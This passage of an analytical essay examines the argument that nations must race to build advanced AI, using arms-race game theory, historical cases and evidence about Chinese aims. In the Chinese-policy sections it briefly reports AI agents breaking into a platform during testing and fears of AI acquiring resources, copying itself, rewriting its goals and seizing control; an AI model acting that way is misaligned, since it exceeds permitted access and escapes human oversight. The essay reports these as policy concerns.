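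The unravelling continues only if there are enough governments at each step to alarm the next group. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a "multiplier condition". For any possible cost of building, the share of governments with a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from falling behind, must be at least as large as that cost. In the example, a quarter of governments have costs below 2, and a quarter of the loss of 10 is 2.5, so the condition holds at that cost. It fails if low costs are rare. If 5% of governments are still committed racers but every other government has a cost between 4 and 8, a 5% risk that the rival builds is too small to make any of the others build, and the unravelling does not spread beyond the committed racers.

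Because moral objections lower the payoff from racing here, they can make restraint safer. But the objections have to be strong, and each side must know that the other very probably shares them, so a government that keeps its objections private does not get this benefit.

Talking can also stop the unravelling, even when nobody can enforce what the two sides say. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which not every government claims to be peaceful, so the claims carry some information. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever the rival does, announce that they are hawks. Two self-declared hawks both refrain, while a hawk and a dove both build, so a hawk always knows what its rival will do. Ordinary governments announce that they are doves, and so do the toughest, who hope to catch their rivals unarmed. An ordinary government can usually trust a self-declared dove,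 because the fairly tough governments have declared themselves hawks and very few of the remaining governments are the toughest kind.

A state that talks to its rival will sometimes trust one that is committed to racing. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet and did not intend to keep the agreement. But if committed racers are rare enough, talking cuts the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, talking cannot prevent a race, because both sides will race whatever they have said.

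Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a bleaker result by changing what the two sides are unsure about. In their model, both sides are unsure about the offence-defence balance, which affects both countries. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence does. Each government gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance, with higher readings indicating a greater advantage for defence.

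A government races even when its reading is high enough to make it certain that it is in a stag hunt and that its rival is certain of this too. Suppose instead that there were some lowest reading at which a government would refrain. A government with exactly that reading thinks its rival's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with a lower reading will race. The government can therefore be at most about 50% confident that its rival will refrain. If restraint requires 92% confidence, as in the catastrophic stag hunt, the government races, which contradicts the supposition. So no government refrains at any reading, however accurate the readings are.

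The proof holds only if the trust threshold is above roughly 50%, and below that, restraint can survive. It also assumes that governments can follow a long chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. No cabinet does this, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions. Letting the two governments talk first did not help in most of the versions they solved, though they could not show that it never would. They also warn against treating the model as a general argument for pessimism. They think its assumptions fit 1914, when governments were unsure what the military technology favoured, but not the years before the Second World War, when the doubt was about Germany's aims.

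Competition over a new technology probably resembles 1914 in this respect, because neither side yet knows how large the winner's advantage will be. Two governments could be honest with each other about their intentions and still race, because each fears that the other has seen something in the technology that makes winning irresistible.

### When the rivals meet again

In the game described so far, each side chooses only once, but a contest that lasts for decades involves many choices. The prospect of retaliation can then make restraint the better choice, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

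Suppose a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 is repeated, and if either side ever races, the other races in every later round. The side that races first gains 1 in that round, getting 4 instead of 3, then loses 1 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 3. If it values each round half as much as the one before, the later losses are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, equal to the initial gain. So restraint holds if each side weights the next round at 0.5 or more. This weight depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round, which may be lower if, for instance, a government expects to lose office.

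Secrecy raises the weight that countries must give to future payoffs for restraint to be rational. If the cheater collects its extra payoff for three rounds before the rival finds out and responds, that weight has to be about 0.79. The length of a round therefore matters. A country that builds missiles in fields where satellites can photograph them may face a response within months, while one that trains engineers in secret could have several years before its rival responds.

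Restraint fails if the first win ends the game, because the loser has no later round in which to retaliate. Suppose instead that one round of cheating has a 25% chance of winning for good, so that the cheater gets 4 in every round from then on, and otherwise brings the usual retaliation. The required weight then rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the chance of a permanent win is 50%, no weight is high enough. The case for restraint through repetition is therefore weakest for technologies that give the winner lasting control, which is the kind that supporters of the race argument describe.

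Repetition creates further problems when the two sides misread each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky studied a repeated stag hunt in which the players take turns to move first and the second mover sometimes mistakes restraint for racing. If both sides know when a mistake has happened, two peaceful rivals eventually learn to trust each other, because each gets as many chances as it needs. If only the side that made the mistake knows what it thought it saw, conflict can be permanent. A country that showed restraint last year and sees its rival race this year cannot tell whether the rival is hostile or mistook that restraint for racing. If the players remember only the recent past, long periods of peace alternate with bouts of conflict.

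Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree with Kydd, who concluded that few of the conflicts we observe are tragedies between states that both wanted only security, and that these become rarer as information improves. In their repeated model, such tragedies can remain common even when mistakes are extremely rare, because a single mistake can do lasting damage. Kydd's conclusion came from a game played once, so the repeated model is the better guide to a long rivalry. But its players care only about the present round, and a more patient government might accept a few bad years to find out what its rival wants.

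### Why the label persists

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be prominent because it is convenient to analyze. It has one equilibrium, which gives analysts a definite prediction, while the stag hunt and chicken have several. The paper argues that these other two games seem more apt in many cases.

The label can also hide reasoning that belongs to a different game. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare present the Cold War arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, and explain that each superpower's best strategy was to keep building weapons because it could not be sure the other had stopped. A state that builds because of that doubt is in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma the doubt is irrelevant, since each side would build even if it knew the other had stopped.

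Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of American thinking about deterrence, made the same move for nuclear weapons. According to Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015), Schelling began by assuming that both superpowers wanted to coexist peacefully rather than dominate, which points to a stag hunt. He then chose the prisoner's dilemma as the more accurate model because the stakes were high and neither side could be certain of the other's intentions. His solution was for each side to keep enough protected weapons to strike back after an attack.

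Neither of Schelling's reasons makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. High stakes and uncertain intentions raise the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint in a stag hunt, perhaps to an unreachable level, but they do not make the state prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. His choice is a reasonable shortcut for someone who only wants to forecast weapons spending. If restraint requires 99% confidence and no government will ever have it, both sides race just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But the shortcut misleads people who want to stop the race, because talks and better information can work in a stag hunt.

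Amadae objects that the prisoner's dilemma label made it seem normal for a state that wants only security to prefer exploiting a peaceful rival. She argues that it also undermined Schelling's own case for mutual deterrence, because the only way out of a prisoner's dilemma was to be able to win at every level of conflict. President Carter made that ability a goal of American policy in 1980. By then, in her view, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, and an arms agreement had removed whatever prisoner's dilemma there had been. Her history is less convincing than her logic, because she traces Carter's change of mind to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, an earlier defence secretary, and it is hard to know how much the prisoner's dilemma influenced Schlesinger's views.

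A race to build advanced AI, like any technology race, is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side would rather race alone than have both sides refrain. Those who think this holds for AI have a serious argument, since a technology that gave the winner lasting dominance would be very tempting to build alone. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about war, where a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Those who disagree reply that a high enough chance of the technology destroying its builder makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint, so the game is a stag hunt. Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves time for safety counts against this reply, because if he is right, a side that races alone runs less risk than one in a close contest.

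Which of these two games the sides are playing does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" is about what happens if the United States refrains and China does not. If he is right, Americans need to be very confident that China will refrain too before they pause. But the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the United States would want to build the technology even if it knew that China never would, and the warning gives no reason to think that it would.

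## Do arms races protect states or lead to war?

In the games above, a mutual race is a single outcome with a fixed payoff. Real races end in different ways, and a state that races to survive gains little if the race causes the war it feared. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Sir Edward Grey's conclusion after the First World War: "Great armaments lead inevitably to war." The 1930s appeared to prove Grey wrong. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the mistake then seemed to be the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

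### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He used x and y for the arms of two rivals, and two equations for how fast they change:

change in x = ky − αx + g

change in y = lx − βy + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how strongly cost and fatigue restrain each side. The terms g and h represent grievances, and are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. The two sides' arms settle at a stable level only if αβ is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost and fatigue outweighs the reaction to the other side's arms.

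Two rivals that each have a reaction of 0.5, a cost of 1 and a grievance of 10 settle at 20 units of arms each. At that level, the rival's arms push each side up by 10, its own grievance pushes it up by another 10, and cost pulls it down by 20. If one side holds its arms at zero, the other settles at 10, because it still has its grievance but no threat to react to. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that one-sided disarmament doesn't last in this model unless the disarmed side is content and its rival is unarmed too. In this example, the disarmed side would rearm and both sides would return to 20.

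With a reaction of 1.2 on each side, kl is 1.44 and αβ is still 1, so both sides' arms grow without limit. If one side held at zero, though, the other would settle at 10. Unilateral restraint therefore reduces the rival's arms most in the races that are hardest to stop. Partial restraint can also end the race; if one side cut its reaction to 0.5 while the other stayed at 1.2, arms would level off at 37.5 units on the restrained side and 55 on the other. The equations don't show whether a country with two-thirds of its rival's weapons is safe.

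Two contented countries can also end up racing. If both grievances are −10 and the reaction stays at 1.2, the countries disarm when both start below 50 units and race without limit when both start above 50. An outside observer would probably mistake the racing countries for aggressors. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increases against total spending, the four points lay close to a straight line, as the model predicts for two similar sides. The line implied that the yearly increase would be zero at a total of about £195 million, about £4 million below actual spending in 1909. He took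 £195 million as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only four points and adds the two alliances' spending together, which hides which one was responding to the other. Between 1909 and 1912, France and Russia raised their yearly spending by about £30 million, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by only £10 million. The German side then added £29 million in 1913 alone. That may have been a delayed response, but Smith notes that the same kind of growth can come from pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, or from both countries reacting to a third. He finds limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in later spending data. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about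 the time both became nuclear powers.

The model's largest omission is that governments make choices. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that thinks ahead might hold back because it foresees its rival's response, or build early because it expects an attack. Governments also react to what they believe a rival has, and those beliefs can be wrong, as with the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s. The model leaves out the decision to attack, too. Richardson interpreted unlimited growth in arms as war, but one of his critics thought bankruptcy was the more natural interpretation.

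### What the record of wars can show

Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some. So states can easily go to war without an arms race. His count doesn't show how often arms races end in war.

In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, compared disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not, and concluded that an arms race made war much more likely. Other researchers criticised his methods and choice of cases, and when Paul Diehl recoded the disputes in 1983, most of the effect disappeared. One difficulty was how to count a war with many participants. If a single war involves nine pairs of enemies that had all been arming, counting each pair separately turns it into nine wars that followed arms races.

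Such decisions matter because there are few arms races to study. Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races* that statistical studies typically find only 20 to 30 involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. If researchers agreed on 25 races and found that 10 had led to war, the observed rate would be 40%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

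Susan Sample tried to resolve the debate in a 1997 article. Crescenzi and Diehl responded in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), asking for better theory and for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be direct if an arms race frightened a government into attacking, indirect if it made disputes harder to settle so that more of them ended in war, and spurious if an earlier quarrel caused both the race and the war. Sample accepted much of their proposal in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups* (1998), with only a few concerns.

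A spurious correlation can be strong enough to hide a real effect in the opposite direction. In the invented example below, an arms race makes war less likely in both kinds of rivalry.

| | Pairs that race | Wars among them | Pairs that do not race | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitter rivals** | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| **Mild rivals** | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| **All rivals** | 240 | 68 (28%) | 760 | 92 (12%) |

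Taken together, the pairs that race go to war more than twice as often as the others, because most of them are bitter rivals, which are likely to fight anyway. Something like this probably happens in the real data. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, a statistical study of why races begin, finds them most likely where rivals compete over something that matters a great deal to them. Countries also go to war over such stakes.

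Studies that start from a list of disputes also leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute. Imagine 100 pairs of states that race and 100 similar pairs that do not. Racing deters disputes, so only 10 of the racing pairs have a serious one, and 5 of those go to war. Among the other pairs, 40 have a serious dispute and 10 go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find that racing doubles the chance of war, from 25% to 50%. Across all the pairs, racing halves it, from 10% to 5%. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argued that a selection effect may have kept earlier studies from separating deterrence from escalation, and looked instead at arms races during periods of rivalry.

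Many scholars now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of hostility. Better quantitative data may not settle the question. Nioutsikos says research on Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate, because it is hard to establish the motives that distinguish an arms race from two countries that happen to build up their forces at the same time.

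### How a race can end in deterrence or war

Fearon's model includes the choices that Richardson left out. Two equal states decide in each period whether to build a unit of weapons. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has a large enough advantage in weapons, and the loser ceases to exist.

If conquest is valuable enough, both states build arms until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Then they stop building, and neither attacks. How much they build depends on the offence-defence balance.

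| Advantage an attacker needs to win | Units each side builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| **3 to 1** | 1 |
| **2 to 1** | 2 |
| **1.5 to 1** | 3 |
| **1.1 to 1** | 11 |

If an attacker needs no advantage at all, the two sides go on building forever.

This is good evidence that the race argument can be valid. When an attacker needs an advantage of 1.5 to 1, a state that skips any of the first three rounds gives its rival the means to conquer or coerce it. But the result depends on what the states want. If the weapons cost more than the states would gain from conquest, neither state builds them and both are safe.

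A race can also lead to war before the two sides have built much, because they may prefer fighting to paying for years of weapons. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, each state has an income of 1 per period and a unit of weapons costs 0.5. Each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and the winner of a war has an income of 1.8 from then on. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 0.9 per period, 0.1 less than peace without further building. If the states need two more rounds of building to reach a stable level, the weapons cost them an average of about 0.095 per period over the long run, so they build. If they need three, the average is about 0.136, so they fight. Both would be better off with binding promises not to attack, but under anarchy neither can make one.

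Fearon concludes that a stronger offence makes this kind of war more likely, because states have to build more before they are safe. But Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states are worst off when the offence has only a moderate advantage. They then need large forces to deter an attack, and the wars that do occur are long and destructive. When the offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

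Rivals behave less predictably when their aims differ, as when a greedy state faces a security seeker. If the security seeker is certain to arm, the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it can't use. But if the greedy state is certain not to arm, the security seeker can save its money too, which gives the greedy state a reason to arm after all. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do. In Fearon's five numerical examples, the security seeker usually armed and the greedy state gave up, and the overall chance of war was between 0.2% and 1.5%. If both sides armed in the early stage, however, the chance of war from that point ranged from about 2.5% to 46%. These percentages describe the model, not any real rivalry, but they suggest that an arms race can be unlikely to end in war when it begins and much more dangerous later.

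Fearon also considered two states that are unsure of each other's aims. With the figures from the first of those five examples, a peaceful state arms if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is more than about 13%. Peaceful and greedy states then both arm, and the race ends in a stable peace. The peaceful states waste money, but they avoid the risk of facing a greedy state unprepared.

Restraint is harder to sustain in the model than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a cheated state may not survive to retaliate. No agreement can therefore hold arms below the level at which both sides would have stopped anyway, though an agreement could lower that level by making it harder to build in secret. But some of the model's assumptions favour the race argument. The states begin with no weapons, so one missed round can be fatal, whereas most real governments already have forces that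 give them some time to respond. The basic model also includes no advantage to striking first, which removes one of the main ways a build-up could cause a war.

### Telling a necessary race from a mistaken one

In Glaser's account of the security dilemma, a state can be right to arm even when this provokes a response from its rival. Whether arming was a mistake depends on whether the state had a safer option. Suppose a state faces a 30% risk of attack if it does nothing and a 20% risk if it matches its rival's offensive weapons. Racing makes this state safer, even though one such race in five still ends in war. But if the state could have cut the risk to 10% by building fortifications, which would not threaten its rival, racing was a mistake.

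Historical evidence usually can't show whether an arms race made a state safer or made war more likely, because nobody observes what would have happened if the state had chosen differently. It does rule out Grey's claim that arms races lead "inevitably" to war, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades without going to war with each other. The claim that races make war more likely is plausible for some rivalries, but as a general rule it rests on few cases and on correlations that could equally well arise because a bitter quarrel causes both the race and the war. The claim that racing makes a state safer has better support in theory, provided that the rival would attack a weaker state and that both sides can reach a stable level of arms at a bearable cost. Hitler's Germany was such a rival, which is why the 1930s are the strongest historical case for arming.

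A race for a new technology may fail to meet the second condition. States in Fearon's model become safe because a sudden advance matters less as both sides' forces grow. If an attacker needs a 1.5 to 1 advantage and can add only one unit before its rival notices, the two sides can stop at 3 units each. If it can add five units in secret, they cannot stop until each has 11. If a breakthrough would let the first side to reach it win regardless of the other's existing forces, no stopping point exists. Racing then gives a state a chance of winning, but it does not make the state safe while the race lasts.

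## Will the rival build it whatever we do?

The first premise of the race argument, "they will build it whatever we do", means that the rival would keep building even if the government stopped. A government that is still racing can't observe this, so learning that the rival has a programme does not show that it would continue alone.

### Three kinds of rival

The right policy depends on which kind of rival a country faces. A committed racer builds the technology whatever anyone else does. A reactive racer builds it only because the other country is building it, and would stop if it trusted that country to stop. A rival may also not be racing, because it has given up on the technology or wants only a harmless version of it.

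| The rival | If the group refuses to build | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed racer** | The rival builds anyway | Race, or find some other protection |
| **Reactive racer** | The rival stops too, if it can see that the group has stopped | Conditional refusal, with ways to check |
| **Not racing** | Nothing changes | Keep watch, and avoid giving the rival a reason to start |

A rival might be a committed racer, which would build the technology whatever the government did, a reactive racer, which races only because the government does, or a country that only wants the technology's commercial uses. A government often can't tell from intelligence reports which of these it faces. Suppose it thinks the three are equally likely, and then learns that the rival is building large laboratories. Either kind of racer would be 90% likely to build them while the government is racing, and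 a country with only commercial aims might be 50% likely to. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the rival is a committed racer rises from 33% to just 39%. More reports of the same kind would slowly rule out the commercial explanation, but they would never distinguish a committed racer from a reactive one, because the two behave alike as long as the government races.

A government can test whether its rival is reactive, racing in response to it, or committed to building the technology regardless, by visibly slowing down for a few months. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactive rival would be 60% likely to slow down in return and a committed one 10% likely. A government that began with even odds would then be about 86% sure that its rival was reactive if the rival slowed down, and about 69% sure that it was committed if it did not. The test can fail if the rival does not notice the slowdown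 or takes it for a trick, and it uses up part of any lead the government has.

The premise that "they" will build it whatever we do is easier to defend when "they" can mean anyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead regardless, the chance that at least one will is 65%. But the argument from national survival applies only if the rival could plausibly win and threaten conquest, and Rendall and colleagues place only the United States and China at the forefront of AI.

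### What past rivals were building

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Germany did start a uranium project that year. But in 1942, as the American project was becoming a vast industrial effort, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The remaining German programme was much smaller and aimed mainly at building a reactor.

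The Americans did not know this. In November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left around the end of that year, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States used its bombs against Japan.

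Racing to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, given what Hitler might have done with one and how little anyone outside Germany knew about the German programme. But the belief that Germany was racing too was already out of date, and when the evidence arrived, the Manhattan Project continued for other reasons. A government that justifies a programme by a rival's work should decide in advance what it will do if it learns the rival has stopped.

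During the supposed missile gap, the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles, but far more slowly than Americans thought. It tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In early 1960, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 of these missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Later evidence suggested that the true figure was about four.

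The analysts had based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce, which was much more than Soviet leaders had decided to buy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the mistake easier by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. A weak rival may want to appear committed to the race to deter attack, so its own claims can be poor evidence too.

Some races have been for capabilities that nobody could have. During the Korean War, captured American airmen made false confessions to germ warfare, and American officials feared that communist governments had found a way to control minds. In April 1953 the CIA approved MKUltra, a programme of experiments with drugs, hypnosis and other methods, in which it gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Researchers who studied the prisoners' treatment attributed the confessions to isolation, exhaustion and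 relentless pressure, not to any secret technique. In 1972, prompted partly by reports of Soviet research on psychic powers, the CIA began funding experiments in "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places with the mind. American agencies spent about $20 million on such work before ending it in 1995, when a review found that it had never produced intelligence anyone could act on.

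Soviet scientists did study psychic powers, so the premise was partly true in that case. But a rival's interest in a technology is weak evidence that it works, especially if the rival is interested because it has heard that the other side is interested too. In MKUltra, the ethical harm was also immediate and certain, while the capability meant to justify it never appeared.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the CIA's estimate from that year put the most likely date at 1953. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty to give such weapons up, which is the strongest case of a rival that did race. Confident estimates have been wrong in both directions, by several years or by a factor of ten or more, so rivals are not always less advanced or less determined than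 they seem.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American version of the premise is usually that China will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) unless the United States does so first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of advanced AI, rejects it. In a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that China's strategy puts long-term development first, whereas companies in Silicon Valley are pursuing superintelligence.

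Who promotes a story doesn't settle whether it is true, since Americans also did most of the talking about the Soviet bomb. Rendall and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add "at any rate in public", which matters because a government with a secret programme might look the same.

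Chinese writing on AI strategy gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. In June 2026, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"). Yang (2026) describes AI as a new tool of production that extends human abilities, and rejects developing it as a mind independent of people. He lists China's strengths as electricity, factories, data and places to use the technology. But he also wants China to move from following other countries to leading them, so he is describing a contest, though mainly over useful applications.

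Chinese companies have been more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, set out a roadmap to superintelligence and called AGI only a starting point. Mint (2026) reported that Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on systems that can improve themselves. Tang also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance". Z.AI and other Chinese companies say that AGI is their goal. These announcements make it hard to maintain that nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence, though they do not show that China has a national programme to build it.

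Senior officials have come closer to the language of a race. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the journal of China's cyberspace regulator that AI was the main arena of global technological competition and a new track for great-power rivalry, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats because they could make cyberattacks cheaper and easier. His job is to look for foreign threats, so his article is better evidence of how China's security services see American AI than of a plan to reach superintelligence.

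China's response to Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, is more revealing. According to Mint, Beijing reacted to its release with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had done so. A country that builds in response to its rival would behave this way. A country set on building the technology regardless might too, but it would presumably have been working on the capability already and would have needed less pushing.

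Chinese officials also take the danger of AI seriously. In 2024 the cyberspace regulator wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later referred to risks that threaten human survival. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July 2026 that AI had always carried a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction.

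These worries have not led to calls to refuse AI. Later in July, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published a commentary under the name Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong (2026) accepted that loss of control was a real risk but said the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong recommended faster governance and clear limits on what AI agents may do, and blamed the accident partly on America's preference for leaving AI to the market.

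In early December 2026, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected new calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation.

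However, Gao thought restrictions could target systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The two proposals overlap, because a system that builds its successors could also change their goals. Gao is an adviser and was not announcing policy, and at least one Chinese company is working on self-improvement. Still, his position suggests that China could refuse to slow AI in general and still accept limits on its most dangerous forms.

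China would therefore almost certainly build AI in general even if the United States had none, because it wants the technology for its factories and economy. It seems to be pursuing the capabilities that alarm security officials, such as automated hacking, at least partly in response to the United States. Public evidence shows that a few Chinese companies have ambitions to build superintelligence, but the government's aims remain unclear. Supporters of the race argument often use the strong evidence about ordinary AI to support the claim that China will build superintelligence regardless, but that claim needs its own evidence.

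### How each side reads the other's caution

A proposal to slow down can look like an attack to a country that is behind. Suppose one country trails another by eight months of the leader's work but is moving 25% faster. It will catch up in 32 months. If both halve their speed, it will take 64 months, so even an equal slowdown prolongs the leader's advantage, whatever the leader's motive. If the leader also restricts the other's supply of chips so that both move at the same speed, the country behind will never catch up.

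Amodei's September proposal combined a slowdown with tighter American controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger". China's foreign ministry called the American appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival, Mint reported. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed for *Global Times*, thought talk of runaway AI was a cover for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Li had no evidence that the fear was insincere. But even a Chinese official who believed the fear was sincere could object to the proposal, because it would have kept China in second place.

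Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, and that difficulty was real too. Chip controls make a slowdown safer for an American with this worry because they protect the US lead, but they also make it less acceptable to China. This is the security dilemma again, since the steps that would make one side feel secure enough to slow down give the other a reason to speed up.

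The controls themselves may have worked this way since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Yang thinks that outside pressure often encourages innovation, and that blocked supplies could push China to find a less wasteful approach than adding more chips and electricity. But Chinese strategists have a reason to say that sanctions don't hurt, and Yang himself lists dependence on others for high-end training chips as a major weakness. The controls have probably slowed China's AI and made China more determined to do without American technology.

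The research firm Rhodium Group worries in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that American controls and China's response to them form a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Paraná (2026) calls the same pattern a technological security dilemma, because American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance and China's advances then strengthen the American case for restrictions.

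American behaviour must be hard to interpret from Beijing as well. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington has not consistently been racing either. A Chinese analyst could just as easily attribute it to Nvidia's lobbying, or to a wish to keep China dependent on American chips.

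### How the premise can make itself true

Two countries that would both rather refrain can end up racing because one wrongly believes that the other is committed to building. Suppose each is 60% sure that the other will refrain, in a stag hunt where refraining is rational only above 50%. A widely read report then persuades one government that its rival will race regardless, and its confidence falls to 45%. It starts building, and the other government sees this and builds too. When the first government's officials see satellite photographs of the rival's new laboratories, they conclude that the report was right, because the photographs don't show that the report led to the building.

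Something similar may have followed the missile gap. The United States kept expanding its missile force after learning that it was ahead, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It is uncertain how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, because the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Moscow another reason to arm. But an American who had predicted a large Soviet force in 1960 could have claimed in 1970 to have been right, even if the American build-up had helped cause it.

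Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The most dangerous fiction" makes the same point. Both warn about the future, and no one has shown that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. Chip controls and new American models probably matter more to Beijing than speeches do. Talk matters mainly when it leads to such steps, or when it discourages a government from offering restraint that the other side might have returned.

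In September, Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would really slow down, but there is already some evidence against this. By early December, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both said that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders would want proof, since both men benefit from appearing responsible. If their accounts are true, at least some American restraint did not depend on China's going first.

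### Who gains from overstating the threat

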